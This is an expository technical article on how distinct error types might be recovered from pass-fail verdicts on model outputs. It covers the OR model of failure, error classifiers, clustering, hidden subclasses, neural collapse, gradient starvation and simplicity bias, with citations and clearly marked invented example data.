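# Discovering Error Types from Pass-Fail Labels

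## What pass-fail labels say and what they leave out

Discovering error types from pass-fail labels is a problem in machine learning and AI evaluation. Given a collection of outputs, each labelled pass or fail, the aim is to find the distinct kinds of mistake behind the fails. The outputs may be answers from a language model, programs by students, runs of a software agent, image labels from a vision model, or recordings of a robot at work. The judged system is the model, agent or person that produces them. A pass-fail label covers the whole output and includes no description of what went wrong. An error type is a recurring way of failing that a person could describe and then recognise in new cases, such as giving an answer in the wrong unit.

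Pass-fail labels are common because they take little effort to produce. A test suite can check a program, or a script can compare a final answer with the answer key, without anyone reading the work. In *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning*, Hoq, Pandya and colleagues (2025) counted a student's program as incorrect if it failed any test. By this rule, 28,977 of the 47,764 programs were incorrect.

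Labelling why an answer failed takes more work than labelling it pass or fail, and raters who agree on the verdict can disagree on the reason. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had one language model, the inspector, grade twelve models' answers to maths problems in eleven languages, and asked native speakers to judge 179 of the transcripts. The speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Kappa was 0.093 on whether a wrong answer came from noticing a detail of the problem and then dropping or misusing it. Much of that gap came from the wording of the instructions. When the inspector received the speakers' instructions word for word, its agreement with a second round of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the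 two rounds of speakers. So raters can label reasons fairly consistently, but only once somebody has written a good definition, which requires already knowing the error type.

### The verdict as an OR

Suppose there are K possible error types. For a given output, let e₁ be 1 if the first type is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on up to e_K. Let y be the verdict, with 1 for a fail. The output fails if at least one error is present:

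y = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_K)

The product equals 1 only when every e is 0, so y, the logical OR of the e values, is 0 for a clean output and 1 otherwise.

Psychologists use the same formula in diagnostic testing. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) calls it DINO and gives psychiatric assessment as a typical use, since a person may answer yes to a question because of any one of several disorders. DINO also allows for noise. If an error is present, the verdict is a fail with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance that the test misses it. The verdict can also be a fail when no error is present, with probability g. The corresponding AND model is called DINA, in which a student solves a problem only by applying all the skills it requires. A pass has the same form, since the unit and the arithmetic must both be right and every condition must enter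 the calculation.

Multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning, also uses an OR. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines the label of a "bag" as the maximum of the hidden labels of its parts. In the standard example, from drug research, chemists observe the effect of a group of molecular shapes but not of any single shape. The chemists can list the shapes, whereas in error discovery K is unknown and nobody has yet decided what e₁ stands for.

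Suppose a language model answers 1,000 word problems, and 300 of its answers fail when checked against an answer key. Of these, 150 have the wrong unit, 120 contain an arithmetic slip and 60 drop a condition stated in the problem. The counts add up to 330 because 30 answers have both the wrong unit and an arithmetic slip.

| Errors in the answer (invented data) | Number of answers | Verdict y |
|---|---|---|
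| None | 700 | 0 |
| Wrong unit only | 120 | 1 |
| Arithmetic slip only | 90 | 1 |
| Wrong unit and arithmetic slip | 30 | 1 |
| Dropped condition only | 60 | 1 |

Someone who has only the verdicts sees only the right-hand column. The failure rate would be the same 30% if all 300 failed answers had dropped a condition, but they would need quite different fixes, since a calculator removes slips and does nothing for a dropped condition. The size of an error type also doesn't translate directly into the gain from fixing it. Fixing all 150 answers' unit errors rescues only 120 of them, because the other 30 still contain a slip, and the failure rate falls to 18%. Fixing only the slips lowers it to 21%. Fixing both lowers it to 6%, a larger drop than the two separate gains added together.

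Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, make the same complaint about language model benchmarks, where a wrong answer gets the same score whether it comes from formatting, miscalculation or a defect in the dataset. They sampled about 7,000 failures of 83 models on 35 datasets and arrived at 17 categories, including unit conversion errors, computation errors and missing required elements, which closely resemble the three types in the invented example. But they had a language model read each failed answer, along with any available reference answers, and write down the first major error. The result is good evidence that failures fall into describable kinds, but it gives no evidence that anyone could recover those kinds from pass-fail verdicts alone.

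Recording one error per answer also hides overlap, which may be the norm. In Beesetty's data, 775 of 1,546 failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category. That figure may well be too high, since the inspector found the dropped-detail error 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did in the sample they reviewed. Even so, when a procedure assigns each failure to the first category that fits, the order of checking affects the counts. In these data, the share of dropped-detail errors ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order. With the invented answers, checking units first gives 150 unit errors, 90 slips and 60 dropped conditions, while checking arithmetic first gives 120 unit errors and 120 slips.

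Failures also differ in what would help, even when they involve the same kind of mistake. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separate three situations behind a wrong final answer: the problem is beyond the model, another attempt would succeed, or one step ruined a solution that was on course until then. An arithmetic slip could occur in any of the three. To tell them apart, they had the model continue from many points in its own reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. A pass-fail label records only whether a run failed, which is one of three parts of failure analysis for agents in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The other two are why the run failed and when the failure became inevitable.

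Outputs that pass can also contain errors. *AgentAtlas* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the correct end state by an unsafe path. A correct mathematical answer can also rest on a flawed step. In the OR model, this means that s is greater than zero, and some of the outputs used as examples of success contain the errors the search is meant to find.

### The error classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The error classifier is a binary (two-class) classifier that predicts the verdict from an output of the judged system, usually together with the task. In the invented example, the judged system is the language model, and the error classifier is a separate program that takes a word problem with the model's answer and returns the probability of a fail.

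Many error classifiers are neural networks. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another by means of adjustable weights. The list that a layer computes for an input is the representation of that input at that layer. It helps to picture a representation as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where inputs that the layer treats alike lie close together. The last layer reduces the final representation h to one number, the logit:

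z = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, w · h is the sum of each weight times the matching number in h, and b is a constant. The logit z can take any value, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts it into a probability of failure. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of failure, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. On the invented data, a classifier that gave every input the same logit would do best with about −0.85, which corresponds to the overall failure rate of 30%.

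Training sets the network's weights. The network predicts the probability p that an answer fails, and a loss function scores the prediction, commonly as −log p for a fail and −log(1 − p) for a pass. The algorithm then computes the gradient, which shows which direction of change in each weight would increase the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this over thousands of examples. With this loss, the gradient with respect to the logit is p − y, where y is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. If the classifier gives a failed answer a probability of 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 and training pushes the logit up. At that probability, the gradient is the same for a wrong unit and an arithmetic slip, because both are labeled as fails. If the two errors end up in different places in the representation, the cause must be in the answers and the network.

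Clustering and linear probes are two further tools for examining representations after training. Clustering groups nearby points without using any labels. Some versions require the number of groups in advance; others find dense regions and leave stray points ungrouped. A linear probe is a small extra classifier trained to predict some property from a representation, in the form ŷ = g(W h + b), where h is the representation, W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and reported that classes become easier to separate with a linear rule from each layer to the next. High accuracy shows that the representation contains the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it does not show that the network relies on it. A more important limit for discovery is that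 the researcher has to choose the property beforehand, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. For example, training a probe to detect wrong units requires answers already marked for wrong units. A probe can therefore confirm an error type that someone suspects, while clustering can propose one that nobody had thought of.

### From verdicts to named types

The full procedure has five steps, though few published methods carry out all of them.

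1. Train the error classifier on outputs and verdicts. Check on fresh outputs that it predicts the verdict, and that it does so by more than a shortcut, meaning a property such as length that predicts the verdict without being an error.
2. Locate the part of each failed output that made it fail: a line of code, a step in a calculation, a moment in a recording.
3. Group the failures, or decompose their representations. Ordinary clustering puts each of the 30 doubly wrong answers into one group or the other. A decomposition, for instance by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many), can mark both errors in the same answer.
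4. Name each group or feature in words, usually by having a person or a language model read its members.
5. Test the name on new cases. One way is to plant errors of a known type and see whether the method recovers them.

Clustering failed tasks by the text of their prompts alone requires no training, but *ProbeLLM* (2026) explains that the resulting groups tend to follow topic. Applied to the invented failures, this method would tend to group problems about trains together and problems about recipes together, with unit errors scattered across both groups. *ProbeLLM* therefore adds the model's output and the outcome of the check before grouping. Training on the verdict is another way to make the representation reflect failure more and topic less.

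### Whose errors?

Asking which of the judged system's errors the error classifier has learned to detect is different from asking which inputs the classifier itself gets wrong, a question that applies to any classifier. Suppose the error classifier in the invented example recognises unit errors and slips but passes all 60 answers with a dropped condition. The classifier has failed on those 60 answers, but the number of language model failures is still 300.

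Research on where image classifiers go wrong is nevertheless relevant, because a record of a classifier's right and wrong answers can be used to train a second classifier to detect its errors. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) does this by training a linear classifier for each class to predict, from a general-purpose representation of the image, whether the original model would be right. One of the models studied sorted faces into young and old after training on data with too many older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the new classifiers flagged as errors. Because the method yields only one direction per class, it captures only the most prominent failure in each, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

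"Older women" is a kind of input, however, and the model makes the same mistake each time by calling an old face young. Much of the literature finds kinds of input. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, look for patterns in questions, such as linear equations in one variable, and measure each pattern's coverage and error ratio. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers under the pattern divided by the number of right ones. On 4,900 school maths problems, the older model GPT-4o had only one pattern with at least one wrong answer for every two right ones, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors. Such a pattern helps a user decide when not to rely on the model. But patterns in questions reveal little about what the model did wrong, even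 on the questions they cover, because some mistakes, such as a wrong unit, are visible only in the answer.

### How much the labels give away

A single verdict is very weak supervision. In the invented example, it carries about 0.88 bits of information per answer (a bit is the information in one fair coin toss), while stating which errors are present would take about 1.44 bits. A discovery method has to get the missing information from the outputs, and many published methods have also used other information. Shi, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Semi-Automatic Misconception Discovery Using Code Embeddings*, trained their classifier on one overall verdict but then clustered the failures separately for each of six rubric items. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, look for unknown errors in conversations after training their system on labelled examples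 of known ones. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which deals with robots, no one defines the failure types beforehand, but every recording comes with the moment of failure already marked.

Richer labels exist for language models and agents too. Subhnil and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on final answers alone, others on how often continuations from each step succeeded, and others on the position of the step that caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 agent runs with deliberately inserted errors, each labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of failure. Results from such data do not carry over to pass-fail labels alone. Some titles include the word "unsupervised", but that does not establish which labels were used, so it is worth checking which labels each method used and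 at which step. Even a second column in the answer key can make a difference. If the key in the invented example had marked number and unit separately, it would have identified the 150 unit errors before any training began.

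## Why a classifier trained on two labels can separate more than two groups

Two tiny networks show how training on verdicts can keep error types apart and how it can merge them. Both take two of the e values from the OR formula as inputs: eA for a wrong unit and eB for an arithmetic slip. (A real error classifier has to work these out from the text.) In the two-unit network, the hidden unit hA copies eA and the hidden unit hB copies eB. The logit is

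z = 4hA + 4hB − 2

The one-unit network adds the inputs in a single hidden unit, s = eA + eB, and its logit is z = 4s − 2.

| Answer | Hidden layer, two-unit network | Hidden layer, one-unit network | Logit in both | Probability of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Wrong unit | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Arithmetic slip | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |

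For any answer, the two networks give the same probability of failure, so they have the same loss on any data, and checking accuracy cannot reveal which one training produced. In the invented example of 1,000 word problems, the network with two hidden units puts the 120 answers with only a wrong unit at (1, 0) and the 90 with only a slip at (0, 1), where clustering would easily separate them. In the network with one hidden unit, all 210 have the hidden value 1, so no analysis of that layer can separate them.

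Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, derive a formula that shows exactly what pass-fail training leaves out. Suppose every failure came with one labelled type. The probability of the correct type is the probability of a fail times the probability of that type among fails, so the loss splits in two:

−log P(type) = −log P(fail) − log P(type | fail)

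If an answer has a wrong unit and a network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "wrong unit", 0.2 to "slip" and 0.2 to "pass", the full loss is 0.51. Of this, 0.22 comes from uncertainty about the verdict and 0.29 from uncertainty about the error type. Training on verdicts minimises only the first part. If the network instead assigned 0.2 to "wrong unit" and 0.6 to "slip", it would get the type wrong, but the verdict loss would still be 0.22.

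A network trained on pass-fail labels can therefore learn to separate error types, but the labels do not require it to. Whether it does depends on the structure of the inputs, the network's architecture, its starting weights and any pretraining (earlier training on other data).

### How separate detectors form

If two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so the pair works like the one-unit network. This is one reason training starts from random weights, so that small differences between units can grow.

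*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) proves that, in one simplified case, a network learns to separate clusters that share a label. The examples come from four clusters of equal size. Clusters 1 and 2 share one label, and clusters 3 and 4 share the other. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the unweighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. When a unit's input is small, its output is a third of the cube of that input. The slope is therefore the square of the input, so a unit whose input happens to be twice as large for cluster 1 as for cluster 2 initially moves towards cluster 1 about four times as fast. These early differences grow during training, and units tend to specialise. With high probability, two examples from cluster 1 end up much closer together in the hidden layer than an example from cluster 1 and an example from cluster 2, even though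 the two clusters share a label.

The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and that there are far fewer examples than the cube root of the number of input dimensions. With a million dimensions, that means far fewer than 100 examples. Few real datasets meet these conditions, so the proof shows that separation can arise without help from the labels, but not how often it does.

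The inputs can also lead a network to learn separate detectors. A wrong unit of measurement shows in a word such as "metres", and an arithmetic slip shows in a line such as "7 × 8 = 54". These cues have nothing obvious in common, so a network that takes text as input probably has to detect each one separately before combining them. Sometimes a single detector is not enough. Suppose the only input is the student's number minus the correct one, and an answer fails if it is more than 1 too high or more than 1 too low. The passes lie between the two kinds of failure, so no single threshold separates passes from fails, and a hidden layer of ordinary threshold-like units needs at least two of them. However, if failed answers of every kind tend to be long, one hidden unit that responds to length may get most verdicts right, and the network is less likely to learn other detectors.

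### Hidden subclasses under coarse labels

Some of the first evidence from full-sized networks came from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of the data that can affect a model's training, its performance and the clinical outcome. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The patients without a drain are untreated and in the most danger.

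The researchers then checked whether clustering could have found the split without a radiologist. They ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the features just before the output and compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. So the network's representation separated treated from untreated patients, although its training labels covered only diseases. However, a drain is a shortcut, so a clearly separated cluster may reflect a shortcut too.

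The same procedure failed on X-rays of limbs and joints, where the label was "normal" or "abnormal" and so closer to a pass-fail verdict. "Abnormal" included fractures, metal hardware and degenerative joint disease. The network detected hardware much better (AUC 0.98) than degenerative disease (0.76). Yet the clusters barely separated hardware, which made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one. The clustering method may explain this, since it kept only two clusters and chose them partly by error rate. Still, a network can detect a subclass very well without that subclass showing up as a cluster.

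*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that patient records don't always solve the problem either, because clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata that developers have. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduced GEORGE, a method for datasets with no subclass labels. It models each example as having hidden attributes, each either −1 or +1. Given the attributes, the features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, a fixed function turns the features into an image, and the label depends on some or all of the attributes. Each combination of attributes is a subclass. For errors, the attributes would be the e values from the OR formula, so an answer with both a wrong unit and a slip would belong to its own subclass. Three error types would give up to seven failing subclasses.

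In this setting, if the network is more accurate on one subclass than another, its representation must separate the two at least partly. The network's output is a function of the representation, so if both subclasses had the same distribution there, the network would be right equally often on both. This argument doesn't apply to error types that the error classifier detects equally well, such as wrong units and slips, which both have a logit of 2 in the tiny networks.

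GEORGE trains a network on the coarse labels, takes the representation from the layer before the output, reduces its dimensions and clusters each class separately. A second stage trains a new network to do well on its worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image tasks with two labels each:

- Waterbirds, where the network has to tell land birds from water birds and 95% of the birds appear on the matching background
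- U-MNIST, where it decides whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s
- ISIC, where it classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant
- CelebA, where it decides whether a person is blond

The table lists the best-matching cluster for each hard subclass. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that is in the cluster.

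| Task | Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| ISIC | Benign, no coloured patch in the image | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC | Benign, diagnosed by biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

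Every cluster beat chance, and clusters reached these values in all training runs, except for the 8s (80% of runs) and the biopsy cases (70%). Precision matters more for discovery than for retraining, which was GEORGE's purpose. About 86% of the "blond men" cluster consists of blond women, so a person looking through it would be unlikely to name it after the men. The biopsy cases are the most encouraging result because the researchers had not set out to recover them. They appeared when the images without a patch split into two clusters.

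On CelebA, the problem was the representation. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, precision for blond men rose to 0.93, while recall fell to 0.68. But on the other three datasets, GEORGE performed better with the network trained on the task than with BiT. An error classifier for text often starts from a pretrained language model, so it would make sense to cluster its representation both before and after training on the pass-fail labels, to see which groups were already there without them.

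### Neural collapse

Long training could in principle erase the groups. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. In the last hidden layer, examples with the same label draw together towards a single point, and the averages of the classes spread out evenly. With two labels, complete collapse would leave one point for passes and one for fails, and there would be nothing to cluster. A common measure of the first effect is

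NC1 = (1/C) × Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance of examples around their own class average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse (roughly, division by Σ_B), and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC1 falls towards 0 as the spread within classes becomes small compared with the distance between class averages.

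NC1 is a ratio, so it can be near zero even when the fails form separate groups. Suppose the averages of passes and fails are 10 apart, the averages of two types of fail, wrong units and slips, are 0.1 apart, and individual answers scatter by about 0.01 around the average of their own type. The fails then look like one dot on a plot of all the answers, but they form two clear groups on a plot of only the fails.

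Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in practice. They took CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse. Even then, the last hidden layer's representations of two dog images were on average closer together than those of a dog and an airplane. This difference remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

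To measure how well the representations still separated the original classes, the researchers reduced the representations within each merged class to two dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten recovered groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. But the researchers supplied the number of groups and used the true labels to match groups to classes. In error discovery, nobody knows the number of types in advance, and one type may be fifty times as common as another.

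The same structure also appeared in DenseNet, another image architecture, but not in the older VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. The ten original classes emerged early in training, and the five merged labels influenced the grouping later, so it may be worth saving copies of the error classifier at several points during training.

### Similar subclasses tend to merge

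Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 natural categories that group the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The network separated only some of the classes within a category. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stood apart from buses and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. When the researchers instead assigned the classes to 20 categories at random, so that classes in the same category often had little in common, the classes separated much better.

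Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, measured this contrast layer by layer. One of their datasets had 13 broad categories with four subclasses each. They trained networks on the broad categories only, clustered the images within each category, and scored how well the clusters matched the true subclasses (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). With natural categories, the scores were low in every layer, though above zero. Shuffling the subclasses among the categories raised the scores substantially in both architectures they compared, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Their explanation is that a network can learn features that all the subclasses in a category share, or learn separate features for each subclass and combine them. The subclasses in a shuffled category have little in common, so there are few shared features to learn.

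Pirovano and colleagues describe the same choice geometrically. A network can tell animals from vehicles without telling cats from dogs, so the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant for that task. If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network needs that boundary. In their experiments, training on the four separate classes gave consistently better accuracy than training on two labels on the mixed task, but never on animals against vehicles. They did not cluster the representations of the networks trained on two labels, so it can only be inferred that pass-fail training is more likely to separate error types when the network must tell them apart to predict the verdict. They have no general measure of redundancy, but one of their rough indicators is easy to compute. Redundancy is probably high if a simple linear classifier predicts the coarse label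 well from the raw inputs.

What the labels are about also matters. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs divided into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. Most of the labels came from splitting the images along the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's representation. A network trained on eight such classes matched millions of human similarity judgments about 1,854 kinds of object better than a network trained on all 1,000 classes did. Animals, food and vehicles formed visible groups, although these were not the training labels. But when the labels came from raw pixel statistics such as brightness and contrast, the networks matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.

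Eight classes are still more than two, and broad groups such as food are easier to keep apart than subtle ones. The labels derived from a pretrained network also carry some of its knowledge, although eight handmade classes based on distinctions such as natural or artificial worked nearly as well. The pixel result is more useful for error discovery, because pass-fail labels that mostly follow a surface property such as length may produce a similarly poor representation, even if the error classifier is accurate.

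### Which layer to read

The output depends on the last hidden layer only through the logit, z = w · h + b, so a difference between two representations that is at right angles to w has no effect on it. In the two-unit network, w is (4, 4), a wrong-unit error is at (1, 0), and a slip is at (0, 1). They differ by (1, −1), which changes the logit by 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. The distinction that matters for discovery therefore doesn't affect the output, and the loss on that layer does nothing to preserve it. If the network had another layer that added hA and hB, the two error types would be separate in one layer and identical in the next.

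The earliest layers have the opposite problem. They mostly respond to simple local features and may not yet contain anything that corresponds to an error. This suggests looking in the later layers, but not necessarily the last one, and Nguyen and Kornblith's results partly support this. In VGG-16, the clusters matched the true subclasses best at the first of the three final fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, the match tended to improve all the way to the end. The peak score was lower for a vision transformer, the image version of the architecture behind most language models, than for ResNet-50. When a ResNet-50 was trained with squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy, its scores were about the same through most of the network and then dropped in the last few layers.

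The best layer for a linear probe may not be the best layer for clustering. Nguyen and Kornblith found that the accuracy of subclass probes rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down. A probe can use one informative direction and ignore the rest, but clustering compares whole representations, so variation unrelated to the subclasses can hide the differences between them.

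The researchers could compare layers only because they knew the true subclasses. Without such labels, planted errors can be used to compare layers instead. Training the error classifier more than once also helps. When Nguyen and Kornblith repeated training with only the random start changed, the clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well but often put different images together. The runs largely agreed only in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled categories.

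### From image classes to error types

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, and errors are harder to separate in at least two ways. First, a CIFAR-10 photograph belongs to exactly one class, but an answer can contain several errors, and 30 of the answers in the invented example have both a wrong unit and a slip. GEORGE's model of the data allows attributes to combine, but its clusters still put each image in a single group. Second, training may discard information about one error when another already explains the verdict.

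Errors can also be tiny. An airplane usually fills much of its photograph, but writing "km" instead of "m" adds only one character to a solution that may be hundreds of words long. Two answers to the same problem can be almost identical even if one has a wrong unit and the other has a slip, while two answers with wrong units may share hardly any words if their topics differ. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, images that belonged together also looked alike, which helped the classifier group them. With errors, similarity between the texts often favors a different grouping from the one the researcher wants, and the training signal from the verdicts has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

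How serious this problem is probably depends on the error types. A wrong unit and a slip have different cues, as the airplane and the dog do. The cues for a carrying mistake and a copying mistake in the same calculation are more alike, which makes them closer to the crab and the lobster. Of the three types in the invented example, a dropped condition may be the hardest to detect. The answer can be fluent and correctly calculated throughout, in which case the network can detect the error only by comparing the answer with the problem.

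## Which error types the training signal drops

For each answer, training changes the error classifier by way of a single number, p − y, the predicted probability of a fail minus the verdict. The last layer computes z = w · h + b, so a small change δ in the representation h changes the logit by w · δ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = (p − y) w

The vector w is the same for all answers, so failed answers with the same predicted probability get a push of the same size and direction, even if their errors differ.

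However, training changes h only indirectly, by adjusting the weights of earlier layers, and the effect on h depends on the input. If a hidden unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, the gradient for its incoming weights is (p − y) × wⱼ × x for an answer that activates the unit, and zero for any other answer. Here wⱼ is the unit's entry in w, and x is the list of numbers arriving from the layer below. An answer with "metres" in the wrong place and an answer with "7 × 8 = 54" have different x and tend to activate different units, so the same push on h changes different weights.

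Yang and colleagues saw how strongly inputs influence representations when they randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so nothing in the photographs distinguished the halves. Early in training, the representations moved towards 10 clusters, not 20, and the ten-class pattern was still faintly visible at the end.

### When one error hides another

The size of the training signal depends on what the classifier has already learned. Suppose it gives a logit of 4 to any answer with a wrong unit. Its predicted probability of failure is then 0.982, so the gradient for a failed answer has a magnitude of 0.018, about 28 times smaller than the 0.5 at a logit of 0. If the answer also contains a slip, the classifier has only this small gradient for learning to detect slips.

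In the invented example, 90 of the 120 slips occur without a wrong unit, and the classifier learns to detect slips almost entirely from these. Suppose it detects only wrong units so far. Of the 850 answers with the right unit, 150 fail, so its best estimate for each is a 17.6% probability of failure. Each of the 90 answers with only a slip then contributes 0.824 to the training signal for slips, for a total of 74.1, while the 30 answers with both errors contribute 0.5 in total. If all 120 slips had come with a wrong unit, the total would have been 2.2, and the classifier would hardly have learned to detect them.

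*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case much like this. In its simplified model, every example of a class has one feature, and only some also have a second. The network learns the second feature more slowly because learning the first has already reduced the gradient.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theorem about features of unequal strength, where strength roughly means how large and how common a feature is. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 and z₂* the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

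dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger weakens the response to feature 2. This has been proved for two labels and cross-entropy loss, when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly in the data. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. It also compares only the end points of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way.

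In one experiment, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey versions of the digits reached 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable, but the network trained on coloured digits relied mainly on colour.

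Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, which limits how confident the network can become from colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, and the network learned shape as well as colour. The same change might preserve more error types in an error classifier. However, the researchers used the test images to choose the penalty's strength, and someone looking for unknown error types has no equivalent images.

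### Easy features and hard ones

Training can also drop an error type because it is hard to detect. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits followed an easy rule that a single linear layer can apply, and the last 16 followed a harder rule that needs at least one hidden layer. The hard rule predicted the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied mainly on the easy rule even when it was right only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably recover the hard rule from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

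Hermann and Lampinen call this effect suppression, and they also found it in images. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, one image network represented colour almost perfectly, while shape was harder to read from some layers than before training. The dominant feature was the one that a linear probe could read more easily from the untrained network. This suggests a simple check for error discovery, which is to plant some errors and test which types a probe can find before training starts. A classifier can catch many wrong units by comparing two words, but checking 7 × 8 = 54 takes a multiplication, so arithmetic slips are probably more likely to be suppressed.

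*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied a more extreme version. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one dataset, a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy, and each of many complex features allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% on new data, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the complex features alone, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

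Combining several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem, because they all relied on the same simple feature. Ten separately trained error classifiers may therefore all miss the same error type.

Later work has mostly confirmed the bias. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which each image combines a digit (0 or 1) with a photograph (of a car or a truck). Randomising the digits cut accuracy to about 48%, while randomising the photographs left it at about 99.9%. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) concludes that the bias can do harm even when the groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut. Training could therefore favour an easy error type over a hard one even when the easy one is no more common.

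Much of this evidence comes from artificial combinations of features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general definition of a feature, and that artificial datasets make it easier to say what the features are. It is still unknown how often the extreme version occurs with real failures.

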